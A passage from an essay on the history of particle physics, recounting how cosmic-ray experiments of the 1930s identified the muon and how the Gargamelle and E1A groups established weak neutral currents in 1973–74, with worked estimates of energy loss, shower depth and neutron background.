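Physicists could also measure how much energy a particle lost in passing through a metal plate placed across the chamber. The track curved more sharply below the plate than above it, and they could calculate the loss from the difference. But to learn anything about the particle from that loss, they needed a theory of how much energy an electron should lose.

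### Why an electron should have stopped

Hans Bethe and Walter Heitler supplied the theory in 1934. When a fast electron passes close to a nucleus, the electric force deflects it, and a deflected charge can radiate a photon. At high energies the average loss is proportional to the energy the electron still has, so the energy falls exponentially with distance:

E = E₀ e^(−x/X)

In lead, the radiation length X is about half a centimetre, so after 10 cm an electron should on average keep e⁻²⁰ of its energy, or about two parts in a billion. An electron that starts with more energy should get hardly any farther.

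Bethe and Heitler said in the same paper that this loss was far too large to reconcile with Anderson's measurements. They doubted that a theory that treats the electron as a point could hold above about 70 MeV, because at those energies the electron's quantum wavelength is shorter than the "classical radius" that older theory assigned to it.

At a conference in London that October, Anderson and Neddermeyer reported strong evidence that the formula broke down above 100 MeV. Bethe was in the audience and agreed that quantum theory apparently went wrong at about that energy. Oppenheimer had complained to his brother in June that theoretical physics was "in a hell of a way". He published an article saying that either the formulas were wrong or cosmic rays had some less absorbable component, and he chose the first explanation. Niels Bohr was also inclined to see the results as a sign of something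 fundamentally new about electrons.

*The Absorption of High Energy Electrons* (Neddermeyer, 1935) reports results from about 10,000 photographs that Neddermeyer and Anderson took with a lead plate 0.35 cm thick across the chamber. They could measure the energy loss directly for 166 particles with energies below 150 MeV. Particles with an average energy of 28 MeV lost 51 MeV per centimetre, close to the predicted 60. Those with an average of 124 MeV lost 90 MeV per centimetre, compared with a predicted 230. Neddermeyer put the error at about 30 per cent and wrote of "a complete breakdown of theory" above a hundred MeV.

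This comparison made the gap look bigger than it was. The 230 is the rate at which an electron loses energy as it enters the lead, and the rate falls as the energy does. A rough calculation puts the expected average over 0.35 cm nearer to 170. Neddermeyer mentioned the correction but thought it was probably not very large. Even so, 170 is well outside 90 ± 30 per cent, so the measurements showed that something was wrong. Anderson was more cautious in private, writing to Bethe in June 1935 that the results were incomplete and inaccurate, and that not much could be said about the theory's validity.

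### Could they be protons?

Protons were an obvious alternative, because a heavy particle radiates much less than an electron. Soon after the London conference, Bethe and Arthur Compton suggested that most of the charged cosmic rays were protons. E. J. Williams had proposed protons of both charges, although nobody had yet seen a negative proton.

Anderson and Neddermeyer had already given two reasons in London to doubt that large numbers of fast protons were reaching sea level. The electrons that cosmic rays knocked out of metal plates did not have the energies that protons would give them. Some slow protons should also have arrived with the fast ones and left dense, easily recognised tracks, but those tracks were missing.

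The two men later took their equipment up Pike's Peak in Colorado and did find protons. In *Cloud chamber observations of cosmic rays at 4300 meters elevation* (1936), they reported strongly ionising particles, mostly protons, in about 1 per cent of their exposures. These were a different population from the penetrating particles. They usually came from nuclei breaking up, and their directions had little relation to that of the incoming rays.

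The proton explanation remained hard to rule out at very high energies, where protons and lighter particles leave similar tracks. Physicists needed photographs of a penetrating particle slow enough that a proton of the same momentum would have left a visibly different track, and such photographs were rare.

### How showers changed the question

Cloud chambers also recorded *showers*, sprays of particles that sometimes seemed to burst from a single point and were the most dramatic events in the photographs. Street and Rossi both recalled that in 1935 most people thought the shower particles were the new and strange ones, and that the penetrating particles were ordinary high-energy electrons that did not follow the Bethe–Heitler formula. Among themselves, Anderson and Neddermeyer called the electrons that lead absorbed easily "red" and those that went through it "green".

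Street and Stevenson then compared the two populations. They reported in 1936 that a particle from a shower had almost a 25 per cent chance of producing another shower, while a cosmic-ray particle picked at random had a 2 in 1,000 chance. This showed that the two populations differed, but not which kind was the ordinary electron.

Two pairs of theorists settled that by calculating what a shower should look like if quantum electrodynamics were correct. Homi Bhabha and Heitler worked in Britain, and Carlson and Oppenheimer worked in California, publishing *On Multiplicative Showers* in 1937. Both pairs started from two known processes. A fast electron radiates a photon near a nucleus, and near another nucleus the photon turns into an electron and a positron, the electron's positive counterpart. Those radiate in turn, and each step turns one particle into two. In lead, a step takes about half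 a centimetre.

After t steps there are about 2ᵗ particles. A shower of 30 particles needs about 5 steps, since 2⁵ is 32, and should be largest after 2.5 cm of lead. Experimenters had found the maximum at about 2 cm. For "bursts" of 1,000 particles, the rule gives 10 steps, or 5 cm, which is also about what they had found.

The shower dies out because electrons also lose energy by ionising atoms. If each loses an amount β per step, and about half the particles are electrons, the total loss per step is ½β2ᵗ. Adding this up until it equals the starting energy E₀ gives the depth T at which the shower ends:

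2ᵀ = 2E₀ ln 2/β

Carlson and Oppenheimer took β as 6.5 MeV in lead. A 10,000 MeV electron then makes a shower about 11 steps, or 5.5 cm, deep. An electron with ten times the energy makes a shower less than 2 cm deeper. From a fuller calculation that followed the particles' energies, they concluded that 20 cm of lead should absorb practically all electrons and photons below 100,000 MeV.

The theory that had supposedly failed at 100 MeV now explained events with initial energies of thousands of MeV. Direct measurements now also supported it. By the summer of 1936 Anderson and Neddermeyer had found that energy loss rose roughly in proportion to energy up to 400 MeV, as predicted, and they now placed any breakdown of the theory above about 1,000 MeV. Carlson and Oppenheimer saw "absolutely no indication" in the new data that the theory broke down.

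Theory now accounted for the showers but not for the penetrating particles. Carlson and Oppenheimer wrote that either the theory failed at cosmic-ray energies or the penetrating rays contained something other than electrons and photons. In the second case, the rays had to contain "particles not previously known to physics", because some of the penetrating particles had the electron's negative charge.

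Not everyone who did the calculation drew this conclusion. Carlson and Oppenheimer's figures agreed well with Bhabha and Heitler's. For one small shower, Carlson and Oppenheimer expected 4.5 fast electrons at a depth where Bhabha and Heitler expected 4. But Bhabha and Heitler thought that most cosmic rays at sea level could still be electrons and photons, left over from particles that had entered the atmosphere with enormous energy. Carlson and Oppenheimer disagreed. They calculated that even a 200,000 MeV electron coming straight down would leave an average of only 0.15 electrons above 550 MeV at the ground. The showers that physicists had seen under very thick absorbers were even harder to explain this way.

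### What a heavier particle would do

A new particle with the electron's charge but a larger mass would explain the penetration without changing the theory. A nucleus exerts the same force on this particle and an electron, but acceleration is force divided by mass. The power a charge radiates is proportional to the square of its acceleration, so the radiative loss is proportional to 1/m². Carlson and Oppenheimer's formula for radiation contains the same factor.

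A particle 200 times heavier than the electron radiates 200² = 40,000 times less, so the distance X in lead grows from half a centimetre to 200 metres. The particle loses about 0.05 per cent of its energy to radiation in 10 cm of lead. It also loses a little over 10 MeV per centimetre by ionising atoms, so a particle with several hundred MeV gets through the lead but comes out slower.

This argument rules out the electron but sets only a lower limit on the mass. A particle 50 times heavier than the electron would lose less than 1 per cent of its energy to radiation in the same 10 cm, and no cloud chamber of the time could have distinguished that from a loss of 0.05 per cent. The upper limit has to come from ionisation, because a particle as heavy as a proton would leave a denser track at the same curvature.

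### The two experiments of 1937

Either the quantum electrodynamics formula for energy loss was wrong, or the penetrating particles were not electrons but a new kind of particle. A single measurement of that loss could not show which. Both groups resolved this by studying the two kinds of particle separately.

Neddermeyer and Anderson (1937), in *Note on the nature of cosmic-ray particles*, first checked the shower particles. These lost on average about half their energy in a lead plate 0.35 cm thick, which agreed approximately with Bethe and Heitler's theory up to about 400 MeV. Two years earlier, Neddermeyer's group of 124 MeV particles had lost only about a quarter of their energy in a plate of the same thickness, most likely because that sample mixed electrons with muons. Galison also sees the London results as a first statistical glimpse of the muon.

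They then put a bar of platinum 1 cm thick across the chamber, on loan from the Baker Company. Platinum is nearly twice as dense as lead, and by the same formula a centimetre of it should take more than 90 per cent of a fast electron's energy. Particles from showers did lose large amounts. Particles that arrived singly mostly lost little, although many had the same momentum as the shower particles. A failure of the theory at a certain energy should have affected both groups. (A few particles even appeared to gain energy, which Neddermeyer and Anderson put down to measurement scatter and to particles travelling upwards.)

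Two explanations remained. Some electrons might have an unknown property that stopped them from radiating, or there might be particles of unit charge that were heavier than electrons and much lighter than protons. Neddermeyer and Anderson called the second the better working hypothesis, because quantum theory characterises an electron by its charge and mass alone. Their preference was reasonable, but it rested on theory rather than a measurement of mass. They added that the new particles might not all have the same mass.

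At Harvard, a student named L. Fussell had meanwhile photographed showers developing through a series of plates, some only 0.07 cm thick, and found that the particles multiplied step by step as Carlson and Oppenheimer had calculated. Street and Stevenson could then treat the shower particles as ordinary electrons and concentrate on the other particles.

They stacked two cloud chambers and arranged lead and counters so that a particle had to pass through the apparatus to trigger both chambers. The upper chamber sat in a magnetic field of about 7,000 gauss and showed the particle's momentum and whether it had arrived alone. The lower chamber showed whether the particle produced showers. Far more particles got through 6 cm of lead than Bethe and Heitler's theory allowed for electrons of the same momentum, and more than Neddermeyer and Anderson had measured for electrons.

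The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Physicists Trap New Cosmic Corpuscle in "Cloud Chamber"* reported the result in May 1937 and gave the reasons for ruling out each known particle. The new particles crossed 10 cm of lead with little loss of energy and made no showers, so they were not electrons. A proton whose path curved as much would have left a much thicker trail and stopped in the first plate. About as many of the particles were positive as negative, which also counted against protons. Neutrons were ruled out because they have no charge.

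The two groups stopped their experiments for different reasons. Anderson's group had always worked from clear tracks through a plate, and it was persuaded when the energy losses fell into two clusters. Street had used counters for years and distrusted small samples. The decisive evidence for him was the large number of particles whose range did not fit their momentum, even after he and Stevenson had a striking photograph that impressed most theorists more.

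### The track that stopped

That photograph, published in November 1937, did something that the earlier measurements could not. It showed a particle near the end of its path, slow enough to ionise heavily. Suppose such a track has six times the droplet density of a fast electron's. The speed is then about 1/√6, or 0.41, of the speed of light. If the curvature gives a momentum of 29 MeV/c, a unit in which p is the momentum multiplied by the speed of light and expressed in MeV, the particle's mass in energy units is

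m = p√(1 − v²)/v = 29 × 0.91/0.41 ≈ 64 MeV

The electron's mass is 0.51 MeV, so this particle would be about 126 times as heavy. This estimate does not depend on the disputed radiation formula. Two kinds of electron with the same mass could have explained the platinum data, but not a track like this.

Galison gives Street and Stevenson's estimate of the particle's mass as about 200 electron masses in his text and about 130 in his summary table. The lower figure is probably the original, since The Harvard Crimson's *The Scientific Scrapbook* (1938) put the Harvard measurements between 100 and 160. The accepted value is 206, above that range and more than a third higher than their estimate. The error did not undermine their correct claim to have found a new particle, because any mass between the electron's and the proton's 1,836 would have supported it.

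Nobody can say exactly when the muon was discovered. CERN's *Anderson and Neddermeyer discover the muon* dates the discovery to 1936, while Galison finds that most authors choose one of the experiments of spring 1937. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a moment of discovery, and that physicists drew finer and finer distinctions among the rays until a new particle was the only reasonable description of some of them. I find this convincing for the muon because each group had hundreds or thousands of muons on film before it had any reason to separate them from electrons.

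### A known particle with the wrong identity

In June 1937 Oppenheimer and his colleague Robert Serber accepted the new particle and asked what it might be. The Japanese physicist Hideki Yukawa had proposed in 1935 that protons and neutrons attract each other by exchanging a particle of intermediate mass. In a theory of this kind, the range ℓ of the force fixes the mass μ of the particle:

μ = ħ/(ℓc)

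Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and c is the speed of light. The range of nuclear forces was roughly the classical radius of the electron, e²/mc². Substituting this for ℓ gives μ = (ħc/e²)m, or 137 electron masses. Within months, the photograph from Harvard gave an estimate of about 130 electron masses.

Yukawa's idea ran into difficulties over the details of nuclear forces, and Oppenheimer and Serber (1937) wrote in *Note on the Nature of Cosmic-Ray Particles* that it could not serve as "any argument whatever for the existence of the particles". They also pointed out that the cloud-chamber observations were compatible with a wide spread of masses, or with masses well below 50 MeV.

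Other physicists soon treated the cosmic-ray particle and Yukawa's particle as the same. Observations in 1938 and 1939 showed fewer of the cosmic-ray particles at low altitude than absorption alone would leave, which suggested that they were decaying on the way down, at roughly the rate Yukawa's theory predicted. Physicists had not agreed on a name, and according to *Naming of the muon*, a vote at a symposium on cosmic rays split about equally between "meson" and "mesotron".

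Physicists should have worried more about how easily the cosmic-ray particles passed through matter. Yukawa's particle carries the nuclear force, so it ought to collide readily with nuclei, but Rossi's first experiments had already shown cosmic-ray particles crossing a metre of lead. A nucleus attracts a stopped negative particle, and if the particle were Yukawa's, the nucleus should absorb it long before it could decay. Between 1945 and 1947 Marcello Conversi, Ettore Pancini and Oreste Piccioni tested this in Rome, using magnetised iron to separate positive particles from negative ones and bringing them to rest in different materials. In iron the negative particles did disappear, but in carbon most of them lived long enough to decay. Enrico Fermi, Edward Teller and Victor Weisskopf calculated that absorption was about 10¹² times slower than expected.

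Cecil Powell's group in Bristol found the explanation in 1947, in photographic emulsions exposed to cosmic rays. A heavier particle came to rest and produced the familiar lighter one. The heavier particle was the one Yukawa had predicted, now called the pion (*A Brief History of the Muon*, Inference). The lighter one, the muon, is not affected by the strong nuclear force.

For about ten years, physicists correctly believed that a particle of intermediate mass existed but misidentified it as Yukawa's particle. The experiments of 1937 had tested its charge, its radiation and, roughly, its mass. None had tested how it interacted with nuclei, which would have shown whether it was Yukawa's. Galison thinks the mistaken identification made other physicists much more willing to accept the discovery. But neither group had used Yukawa's theory as evidence, so the case for the particle was unaffected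 when the identification proved wrong.

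## Two searches for neutral currents, 1971 to 1974

In the early 1970s, physicists who fired beams of neutrinos at matter expected every collision to produce a muon. Two groups photographed collisions that seemed to produce none. One used the Gargamelle detector at CERN, and the other ran Experiment 1A (E1A) at what is now Fermilab, in Illinois. Each group had such photographs for months before most of its members believed they had found anything new.

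A neutrino has no electric charge, so it leaves no track, and it passes through most matter without hitting anything. When a neutrino of the kind in these beams hits a proton or neutron, it usually turns into a muon. The collision also produces *hadrons*, the particles subject to the strong nuclear force, such as protons, neutrons and pions. Physicists call this a charged-current event because the neutral neutrino has become a charged muon. In a neutral-current event the neutrino remains a neutrino, so the only tracks are those of the hadrons. Both groups expressed their results as R, the number of neutral-current events divided by the number of charged-current events.

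### Why physicists thought such events did not happen

Most of the evidence against neutral currents came from kaons, short-lived particles with a property called strangeness. If neutral currents existed, a positive kaon should sometimes decay into a positive pion, a neutrino and an antineutrino, which would preserve the charge but not the strangeness. David Cline of Wisconsin and Alfred Mann of Pennsylvania, who later led E1A with Carlo Rubbia of Harvard, had separately shown that some decays of this type made up less than one in a million kaon decays.

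A neutrino can hit ordinary matter without changing any particle's strangeness, but few physicists thought this mattered. In 1970 Sheldon Glashow, John Iliopoulos and Luciano Maiani proposed a mechanism that would suppress only strangeness-changing neutral currents. Galison found that experimenters either did not know of it or did not accept it. As late as August 1973 George Myatt, who presented Gargamelle's results at a conference in Bonn, called the kaon limits a major obstacle to theories with neutral currents.

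In 1964 a group at CERN mistakenly reported that, in one simple type of neutrino collision, neutral-current events were at most 3 per cent as common as charged-current ones. The accepted figure is about 12 per cent. In CERN Courier's *Neutral currents* (2003), Donald Perkins, who belonged to that group and later to Gargamelle's, blamed a book-keeping error. A graduate student, Michel Paty, noticed the error and gave a limit of 20 per cent in his thesis, but so few people seemed interested that the group did not publish a correction until 1970. Cline (1993), in *Weak Neutral Currents in Nature*, wrote that the 3 per cent limit discouraged others from looking.

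Steven Weinberg in 1967 and Abdus Salam in 1968 each published a theory that combined the weak force with electromagnetism and required a neutral carrier of the weak force, now called the Z. Experimenters ignored their work until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that theories of this type give finite answers. By the start of 1973 Emmanuel Paschos and Lincoln Wolfenstein had calculated that R for neutrinos should be above 0.18.

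Neither group designed its experiment to measure neutral currents. Both mainly wanted to find the W, the charged carrier of the weak force, and neutral currents were eighth on the list of priorities that the Gargamelle physicists drew up in 1968. E1A as first planned could not have found them, because its electronics recorded a collision only if a muon came out of the back. After Weinberg telephoned Rubbia to urge him to look for neutral currents, the group added a trigger that fired when a collision released enough energy.

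### How a neutron imitates a neutrino

Gargamelle was a *bubble chamber*, a tank of liquid close to boiling in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles that cameras photograph. It was 4.8 metres long and filled with freon, which is so dense that most hadrons stop or hit a nucleus before they can escape. A muon usually escapes along a smooth track. The physicists counted an event as charged-current if any of its tracks could have been a muon. This rule could only make R smaller.

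The beam also struck the magnet, shielding and floor around the chamber, and each collision could release neutrons. A neutron, like a neutrino, leaves no track. If one entered the chamber and hit a nucleus, the cameras recorded a burst of hadrons with no muon, just as they would for a neutral-current event. When the first such bursts appeared in 1971, Jean-Pierre Vialle, of the Orsay group near Paris, thought it curious that they had much more energy than neutrons should have.

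Sometimes the cameras recorded a neutrino producing an ordinary event with a muon inside the chamber, and a neutron from that event causing a second burst of particles farther along. The group called these *associated events* and used them to measure directly how often neutrinos released neutrons energetic enough to produce bursts that could be mistaken for neutral-current events. Earlier bubble chambers had been too small for this, because a neutron could typically cross the whole chamber before it hit anything.

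The group counted only events whose hadrons had more than 1 GeV of energy, since most neutrons had less. It applied the same threshold to charged-current events, without counting the muon's energy. If a 2 GeV neutrino gives half its energy to the hadrons, all 2 GeV is visible in a charged-current event, because the muon carries the other half. Only 1 GeV is visible in a neutral-current event, because the neutrino escapes with the rest. High-energy events are much rarer than low-energy ones, so physicists who compared neutral-current and charged-current events at the same total visible energy would have found too few neutral-current events relative to charged-current ones. Galison suspects that some of the earlier limits were too low for this reason.

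In March 1973 the group had 130 neutral-current candidates and 551 charged-current events from the neutrino beam, a ratio of 0.24. It had 83 and 191 from the antineutrino beam, a ratio of 0.43. The candidates seemed to be spread evenly along the chamber. Neutrons entering at the front should have thinned out over about 70 cm, while neutrinos would interact equally often along its whole length.

Haidt (2018), in *The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents*, describes the euphoria at that month's meeting and the two objections that ended it. The neutrino beam was wider than the chamber, so neutrons could also enter from the sides, spread evenly along its length. An energetic neutron that hits a nucleus in the shielding can also pass much of its energy to another neutron, which carries on. Such a *cascade* could bring neutrons to the chamber from much deeper in the surrounding material than anyone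 had assumed. Haidt, then a young member of the group, thought an even distribution no longer proved anything. The physicists would have to calculate how many neutrons there were.

### One electron at Aachen

The group was also looking for a much rarer event, in which a neutrino bounces off an electron and sends it forward alone. Neutrons hardly ever produce tracks that look like this. Around the end of 1972, a scanner in Aachen, H. von Hoengen, recorded an odd photograph as a muon plus a gamma ray. A research student, Franz Hasert, checked the film and saw that the spiralling track was an electron's. His professor, Helmut Faissner, flew to England to show Perkins prints of the photograph.

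In *Search for Elastic Muon-Neutrino Electron Scattering* (July 1973), Hasert, Faissner and colleagues reported an electron with an energy of 385 ± 100 MeV, travelling within a degree or two of the beam direction. The most likely background came from the few electron-type neutrinos in the beam, which can turn into electrons when they hit neutrons, also producing protons that might be too slow to see. The team estimated that 360,000 antineutrino pictures should contain 0.03 ± 0.02 such events, and put the chance that their electron was background at less than 3 per cent.

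Perkins was convinced as soon as he saw the print, when the group had scanned only about 100,000 pictures. He later admitted that he would have been less confident if he had known that the group would eventually scan about fourteen times as much film and find only two more such events. At that rate, the chance of finding one in the first 100,000 pictures was about 20 per cent. The photograph persuaded many members to work on neutral currents, but the case for the hadron events still depended on how many of them neutrons could have caused.

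### Calculating the neutrons

André Rousset, a leader of the work at CERN, found an estimate that needed very little computing. E. C. M. Young had used a similar argument for a smaller chamber in the 1960s. Let B be the number of fake events caused by neutrons from outside, and AS the number of associated events. Rousset imagined the same material and the same neutrino beam extending in every direction. Neutrons would then enter the chamber as often as they left it, and the number that interacted there, N, would equal the number that neutrinos released there.

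A neutron released at a distance L from the far end of the chamber has a probability of interacting before it gets out of

p = 1 − exp(−L/λ)

where λ is the *interaction length*, the average distance a neutron travels before it hits a nucleus. If ⟨p⟩ is the average of p over all the neutrons released inside, then

AS = ⟨p⟩N

Neutrons from outside must account for the other interactions:

B = N − AS = (1 − ⟨p⟩)N

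Dividing the second equation by the first gives

B/AS = 1/⟨p⟩ − 1

The group's final neutrino sample had 102 candidates and 15 associated events. If L/λ is 1 for every neutron, p is 0.63 and B/AS is about 0.58, so neutrons would account for about 9 of the candidates. For neutrons to explain all 102, B/AS would have to be 6.8 and ⟨p⟩ only 0.13. A neutron would then have to travel on average about seven times the available distance before hitting anything, and physicists already knew that neutrons interact much sooner.

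This estimate did not deal explicitly with cascades. Perkins later gave a simple way to include them. If a neutron keeps a fraction ε of its energy in each collision, and the number of neutrons falls with energy E as E⁻ⁿ, then slowed-down faster neutrons replace a fraction εⁿ⁻¹ of those that collisions remove at any given energy. The distance over which the neutrons die away is therefore longer than λ:

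λ_att = λ/(1 − εⁿ⁻¹)

With n = 2 and ε = ½ it is twice as long. Neutrons that enter at the front come from roughly the last λ_att of shielding, while associated events can begin anywhere in the chamber except about the last λ. This makes B/AS roughly λ_att/(L − λ), where L is now the length of the chamber region the group used. Perkins put λ_att at about 300, L at 600 and λ at 135, in grams per square centimetre (thickness times density). These figures give 0.65, close to the 0.7 he quotes. Without cascades, λ_att would be 135 and the ratio 0.29. The objection about cascades was therefore serious, because they more than doubled the background.

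Haidt and William Fry wrote a Monte Carlo simulation that followed neutrons through the actual magnet and shielding. The task seemed hopeless at first because every hadron from every collision starts its own cascade. But they realised that pions and other mesons could never produce a neutron energetic enough to pass the 1 GeV cut, so they needed to follow only protons and neutrons. They took the energy loss per collision from published experiments, so they had no number they could adjust to suit the result.

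Hasert, Kabe and colleagues (1973), in *Observation of Neutrino-Like Interactions Without Muon or Electron in the Gargamelle Neutrino*, reported the outcome.

| | Neutrino beam | Antineutrino beam |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral-current candidates | 102 | 64 |
| Charged-current events | 428 | 148 |
| Associated events | 15 | 12 |
| R after corrections | 0.21 ± 0.03 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |

The simulation gave B/AS = 0.7, and Rousset's method gave less than 1.0. At a ratio of 0.7, about 10 of the 102 neutrino candidates were fakes, and the remaining 92 give an R of about 0.21. The same subtraction for antineutrinos gives about 0.38. The published antineutrino value is higher because the group also corrected for neutrinos in the antineutrino beam.

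*The Discovery of Weak Neutral Currents in Gargamelle* (Haidt, 2023) gives the predicted B/AS as 1.0 ± 0.3 instead of 0.7, but the difference hardly matters. Even if B/AS were 1.3 and the true average number of associated events were 19 instead of 15, neutrons would explain only about 25 of the 102 candidates. Hasert and colleagues found that neutrons could explain all the candidates only if cascades extended the neutrons' reach to more than 10 interaction lengths, but their best estimate was 2.5.

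They also used the direction of each burst to work out how far the particle that caused it could have travelled through the liquid. The candidates looked as if they were caused by particles with an average path of more than 2.6 metres, at least 3.5 times that of a neutron. To check for cosmic rays, they took 15,000 pictures with no beam and found no event that passed their criteria. Although Haidt had worried about neutrons entering from the sides, they still presented the even distribution of candidates along the chamber as evidence. Perkins explains that most neutrons above 1 GeV in fact travelled forwards and entered at the front.

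Other members studied the background separately. Vialle and a colleague at Orsay wrote a simulation, and so did physicists at CERN. Antonino Pullia studied how quickly neutrons died out in the liquid, and Ettore Fiorini in Milan worked on neutral kaons, which might also imitate neutral-current events. These studies were not fully independent, because the main estimates all scaled the background from the same few associated events and most needed some assumption about cascades. Their agreement was good evidence against a mistake in the arithmetic or programming, but weaker evidence that neutrons behaved as everyone assumed.

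### The decision to publish

André Lagarrigue, who had conceived Gargamelle, came into Vialle's office almost every day with a new possible source of background. Days before the announcement, Fiorini became very worried about kaons, then wrote that he had convinced himself they were not a problem. In early July Rubbia, who also had a post at CERN, let it be known that E1A was close behind. Many participants told Galison that this news settled the matter.

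On 17 July Rubbia wrote to Lagarrigue that E1A had about a hundred unambiguous events, and suggested that each group mention the other's work. Lagarrigue declined. Paul Musset announced Gargamelle's result at CERN on 19 July, and the journal received the paper on 25 July.

Haidt writes that the group submitted the paper once every member was satisfied. But Donald Cundy, one of the most experienced members, told Galison that he had not found it convincing enough at the time. Competition probably brought publication forward by weeks, though the group had already done the main calculations. In the paper, Hasert and colleagues wrote that known backgrounds could not explain most of the events, but that neutral currents, unknown penetrating particles or heavy relatives of the muon might.

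### Muons that missed the detector

E1A had a different background because it used a different kind of detector. Neutrinos struck about 100 tonnes of liquid that gave off light in proportion to the energy released. *Spark chambers*, in which sparks mark the paths of charged particles, stood between the sections of liquid. Behind them was the muon spectrometer, a row of thick magnetised iron blocks with more spark chambers in between. Hadrons stopped in the first block, so any particle that got through was almost certainly a muon. E1A had about ten times Gargamelle's target mass and about ten times its beam energy, but its pictures showed far less detail.

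About a third of the first events had no muon. Mann recalled that neutral currents were the last explanation the group considered. A muon that left the collision at a wide angle would miss the spectrometer, so a charged-current event would look like a neutral-current one. Larry Sulak, an assistant professor at Harvard, went through the film with several undergraduates while the group used simulations to estimate how many muons had escaped. There were more events without muons than escaping muons could explain.

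The table follows the group's value of R over the next eight months. In the autumn of 1973 the physicists rebuilt the detector.

| Date | Detector | R |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 1973 | Original | 0.42 ± 0.08 |
| 14 September 1973 | Original | 0.29 ± 0.09 |
| Mid-November 1973 | Rebuilt | 0.05 ± 0.05 in a draft paper, 0.02 in a letter |
| 6 December 1973 | Rebuilt | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| After 18 December 1973 | Rebuilt | 0.12 to 0.15 |
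| March 1974 | Rebuilt | 0.20 ± 0.05 |

The ratio first dropped because the group replaced the muon angles its simulation had taken from theory with angles measured in the detector. The group also added data from a higher-energy beam, which gave a lower ratio.

The revised paper claimed an effect of 5.2 standard deviations, although 0.29 is only 3.2 times its stated error of 0.09. The 0.09 is the uncertainty in R itself. The 5.2 came from calculating how often the old theory, with no neutral currents, would produce an R as high as 0.29 by chance. This was a reasonable measure for Sulak and Rubbia, who cared mainly about whether neutral currents existed, but it depends entirely on having the right number of escaping muons. In October both of the journal's referees asked for the more cautious measure and for a clearer account of the wide-angle muons.

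### Why the signal vanished

Cline and Mann already distrusted the result, partly because it relied on a simulation. They decided to detect the wide-angle muons instead of calculating how many had escaped. The last spark chamber in the target section was close enough to the collisions to catch these muons, so they turned it into a muon detector by putting a steel plate in front of it. The plate had to be thin so that the chamber could stay where it was. A hadron now had to cross only about a third of a metre of steel to be mistaken for a muon, instead of more than a metre.

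Some hadrons got through the plate, which physicists call *punchthrough*. If a hadron from a neutral-current event reached the chamber behind the plate, the group counted it as a muon and the event as a charged-current one. The change that stopped charged-current events from being mistaken for neutral-current ones had made the opposite mistake more common.

A simplified calculation shows how much the estimate of punchthrough mattered. Suppose the group records 1,180 events, 180 without an apparent muon and 1,000 with one, for a raw ratio of 0.18. Suppose also that the detector catches 85 per cent of real muons and that hadrons get through the plate in 13 per cent of events.

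- The 180 events are then only the 87 per cent in which no hadron got through. The number with no detected muon is really 180/0.87, or 207.
- The other 973 events had a detected muon. Since the detector catches 85 per cent of muons, there were 973/0.85, or 1,145, charged-current events.
- That leaves 35 neutral-current events, and R is 35/1,145, or about 0.03.

If hadrons get through in 30 per cent of events, the same steps give 257 events with no detected muon, 1,086 charged-current events and 94 neutral-current events, so R is about 0.09. The signal is a small difference between large numbers, so a moderate error in the punchthrough estimate can almost erase it. The real analysis was more complicated, because punchthrough varied with the hadrons' energy and their distance from the plate.

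In October the group was using an estimate of 13 per cent. Galison and Perkins both say that this was less than half the true figure, although the group eventually published an average of 21 per cent for the same arrangement. The group had little evidence on which to base an estimate, because no one had studied the hadrons from neutrino collisions at such high energies. Cline had found that neutral currents were absent or extremely rare in every process he had studied, so he also had no particular reason to doubt an answer near zero. In 1993 he wrote that those earlier results had contributed to the group's confusion.

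On 11 October he told colleagues that the new data disagreed with CERN's. On 1 November Physics Today's *CERN and NAL groups claim evidence for neutral currents* (1973) reported that both groups had seen the effect. By mid-November E1A had drafted what Galison calls the "No Neutral Currents" paper, which said that the group had not seen it. Cline had pencilled a note in the margin asking Richard Imlay to do the punchthrough calculation.

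Cline, Mann and Rubbia signed a letter to Lagarrigue, dated 13 November, that gave the corrected ratio as 0.02. Robert Wilson, the laboratory's director, advised them to wait. They never sent the letter or submitted the paper, but Rubbia took an unsigned copy of the letter to Lagarrigue, and Gargamelle's members soon knew what it contained.

### CERN checks the cascades

Many physicists at CERN now assumed that Gargamelle was wrong. One told the group that it had rediscovered the neutron. Another, according to Perkins, bet so heavily against the result that he later lost half his wine cellar. Willibald Jentschke, the director general, called the group in for questioning. The group had already considered all the objections, but it could not prove that its treatment of cascades was right.

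The group therefore tested its neutron program by firing protons of 4, 7, 12 and 19 GeV into Gargamelle in November and December. A fast proton starts much the same kind of cascade as a fast neutron, but physicists can choose its energy and see it arrive. Before looking at the results, the group used the program to predict how far the protons would travel before their first collision and how long the cascades would be. The measurements agreed with the predictions at all four energies.

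This test addressed the weakness that the separate background studies had shared. Galison calls this kind of gain *directness*, in which experimenters measure or remove a background they had previously estimated. The group ran the test only after publishing, and reported the results in April 1974. It had been right in July, but its case then rested partly on an assumption about cascades that it had not tested in its own chamber.

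### The signal returns

Meanwhile several members of E1A were working on punchthrough almost full time. Muonless events became rarer towards the back of the target, and there were two possible explanations. Hadrons from collisions near the plate may have got through more easily, which would hide real neutral-current events, or muons from collisions at the front may have been more likely to escape, which would create false ones. William Ford and Mann were worried about escaping muons, so they relied on the events nearest the plate and got R = 0.057 ± 0.053, but those events were also the most affected by punchthrough.

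In a talk on 6 December, Cline put R between 0.05 and 0.15 and said that the new experiment did not confirm the earlier 0.29. On 13 December he wrote in a circulated memorandum that a muonless signal of about 10 per cent seemed to be present, and added, "At present I don't see how to make these effects go away." He gave three reasons. The simulation now yielded R = 0.1. The events were spread through the detector as neutrino collisions should be. Five of the 20 candidates had no hint of a wide-angle track and were near the centre of the detector, where an escaping muon should have been easy to see because it would have been well separated from the hadrons.

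On 18 December Bernard Aubert, Ta-Yung Ling and Imlay finished a detailed study of punchthrough. The study raised R to between 0.12 and 0.15. Mann spent the following weeks re-examining the photographs. In February the group decided to publish its original paper after all, and in March it sent a second paper on the rebuilt detector.

In *Further Observation of Muonless Neutrino-Induced Inelastic Interactions*, Aubert, Benvenuti and colleagues measured the punchthrough in their own data. They selected events in which one particle had passed through the thick iron farther back, and so was certainly a muon, and counted how often other particles had also crossed the thin plate. They then calculated R using three ways of identifying muons.

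| Muon identified by | Share of muons caught | Punchthrough |
|---|---|---|
| Counter or spark chamber behind the thin plate | 0.89 | 0.21 |
| Spark chamber alone | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Detectors behind the thick iron | 0.79 | 0 |

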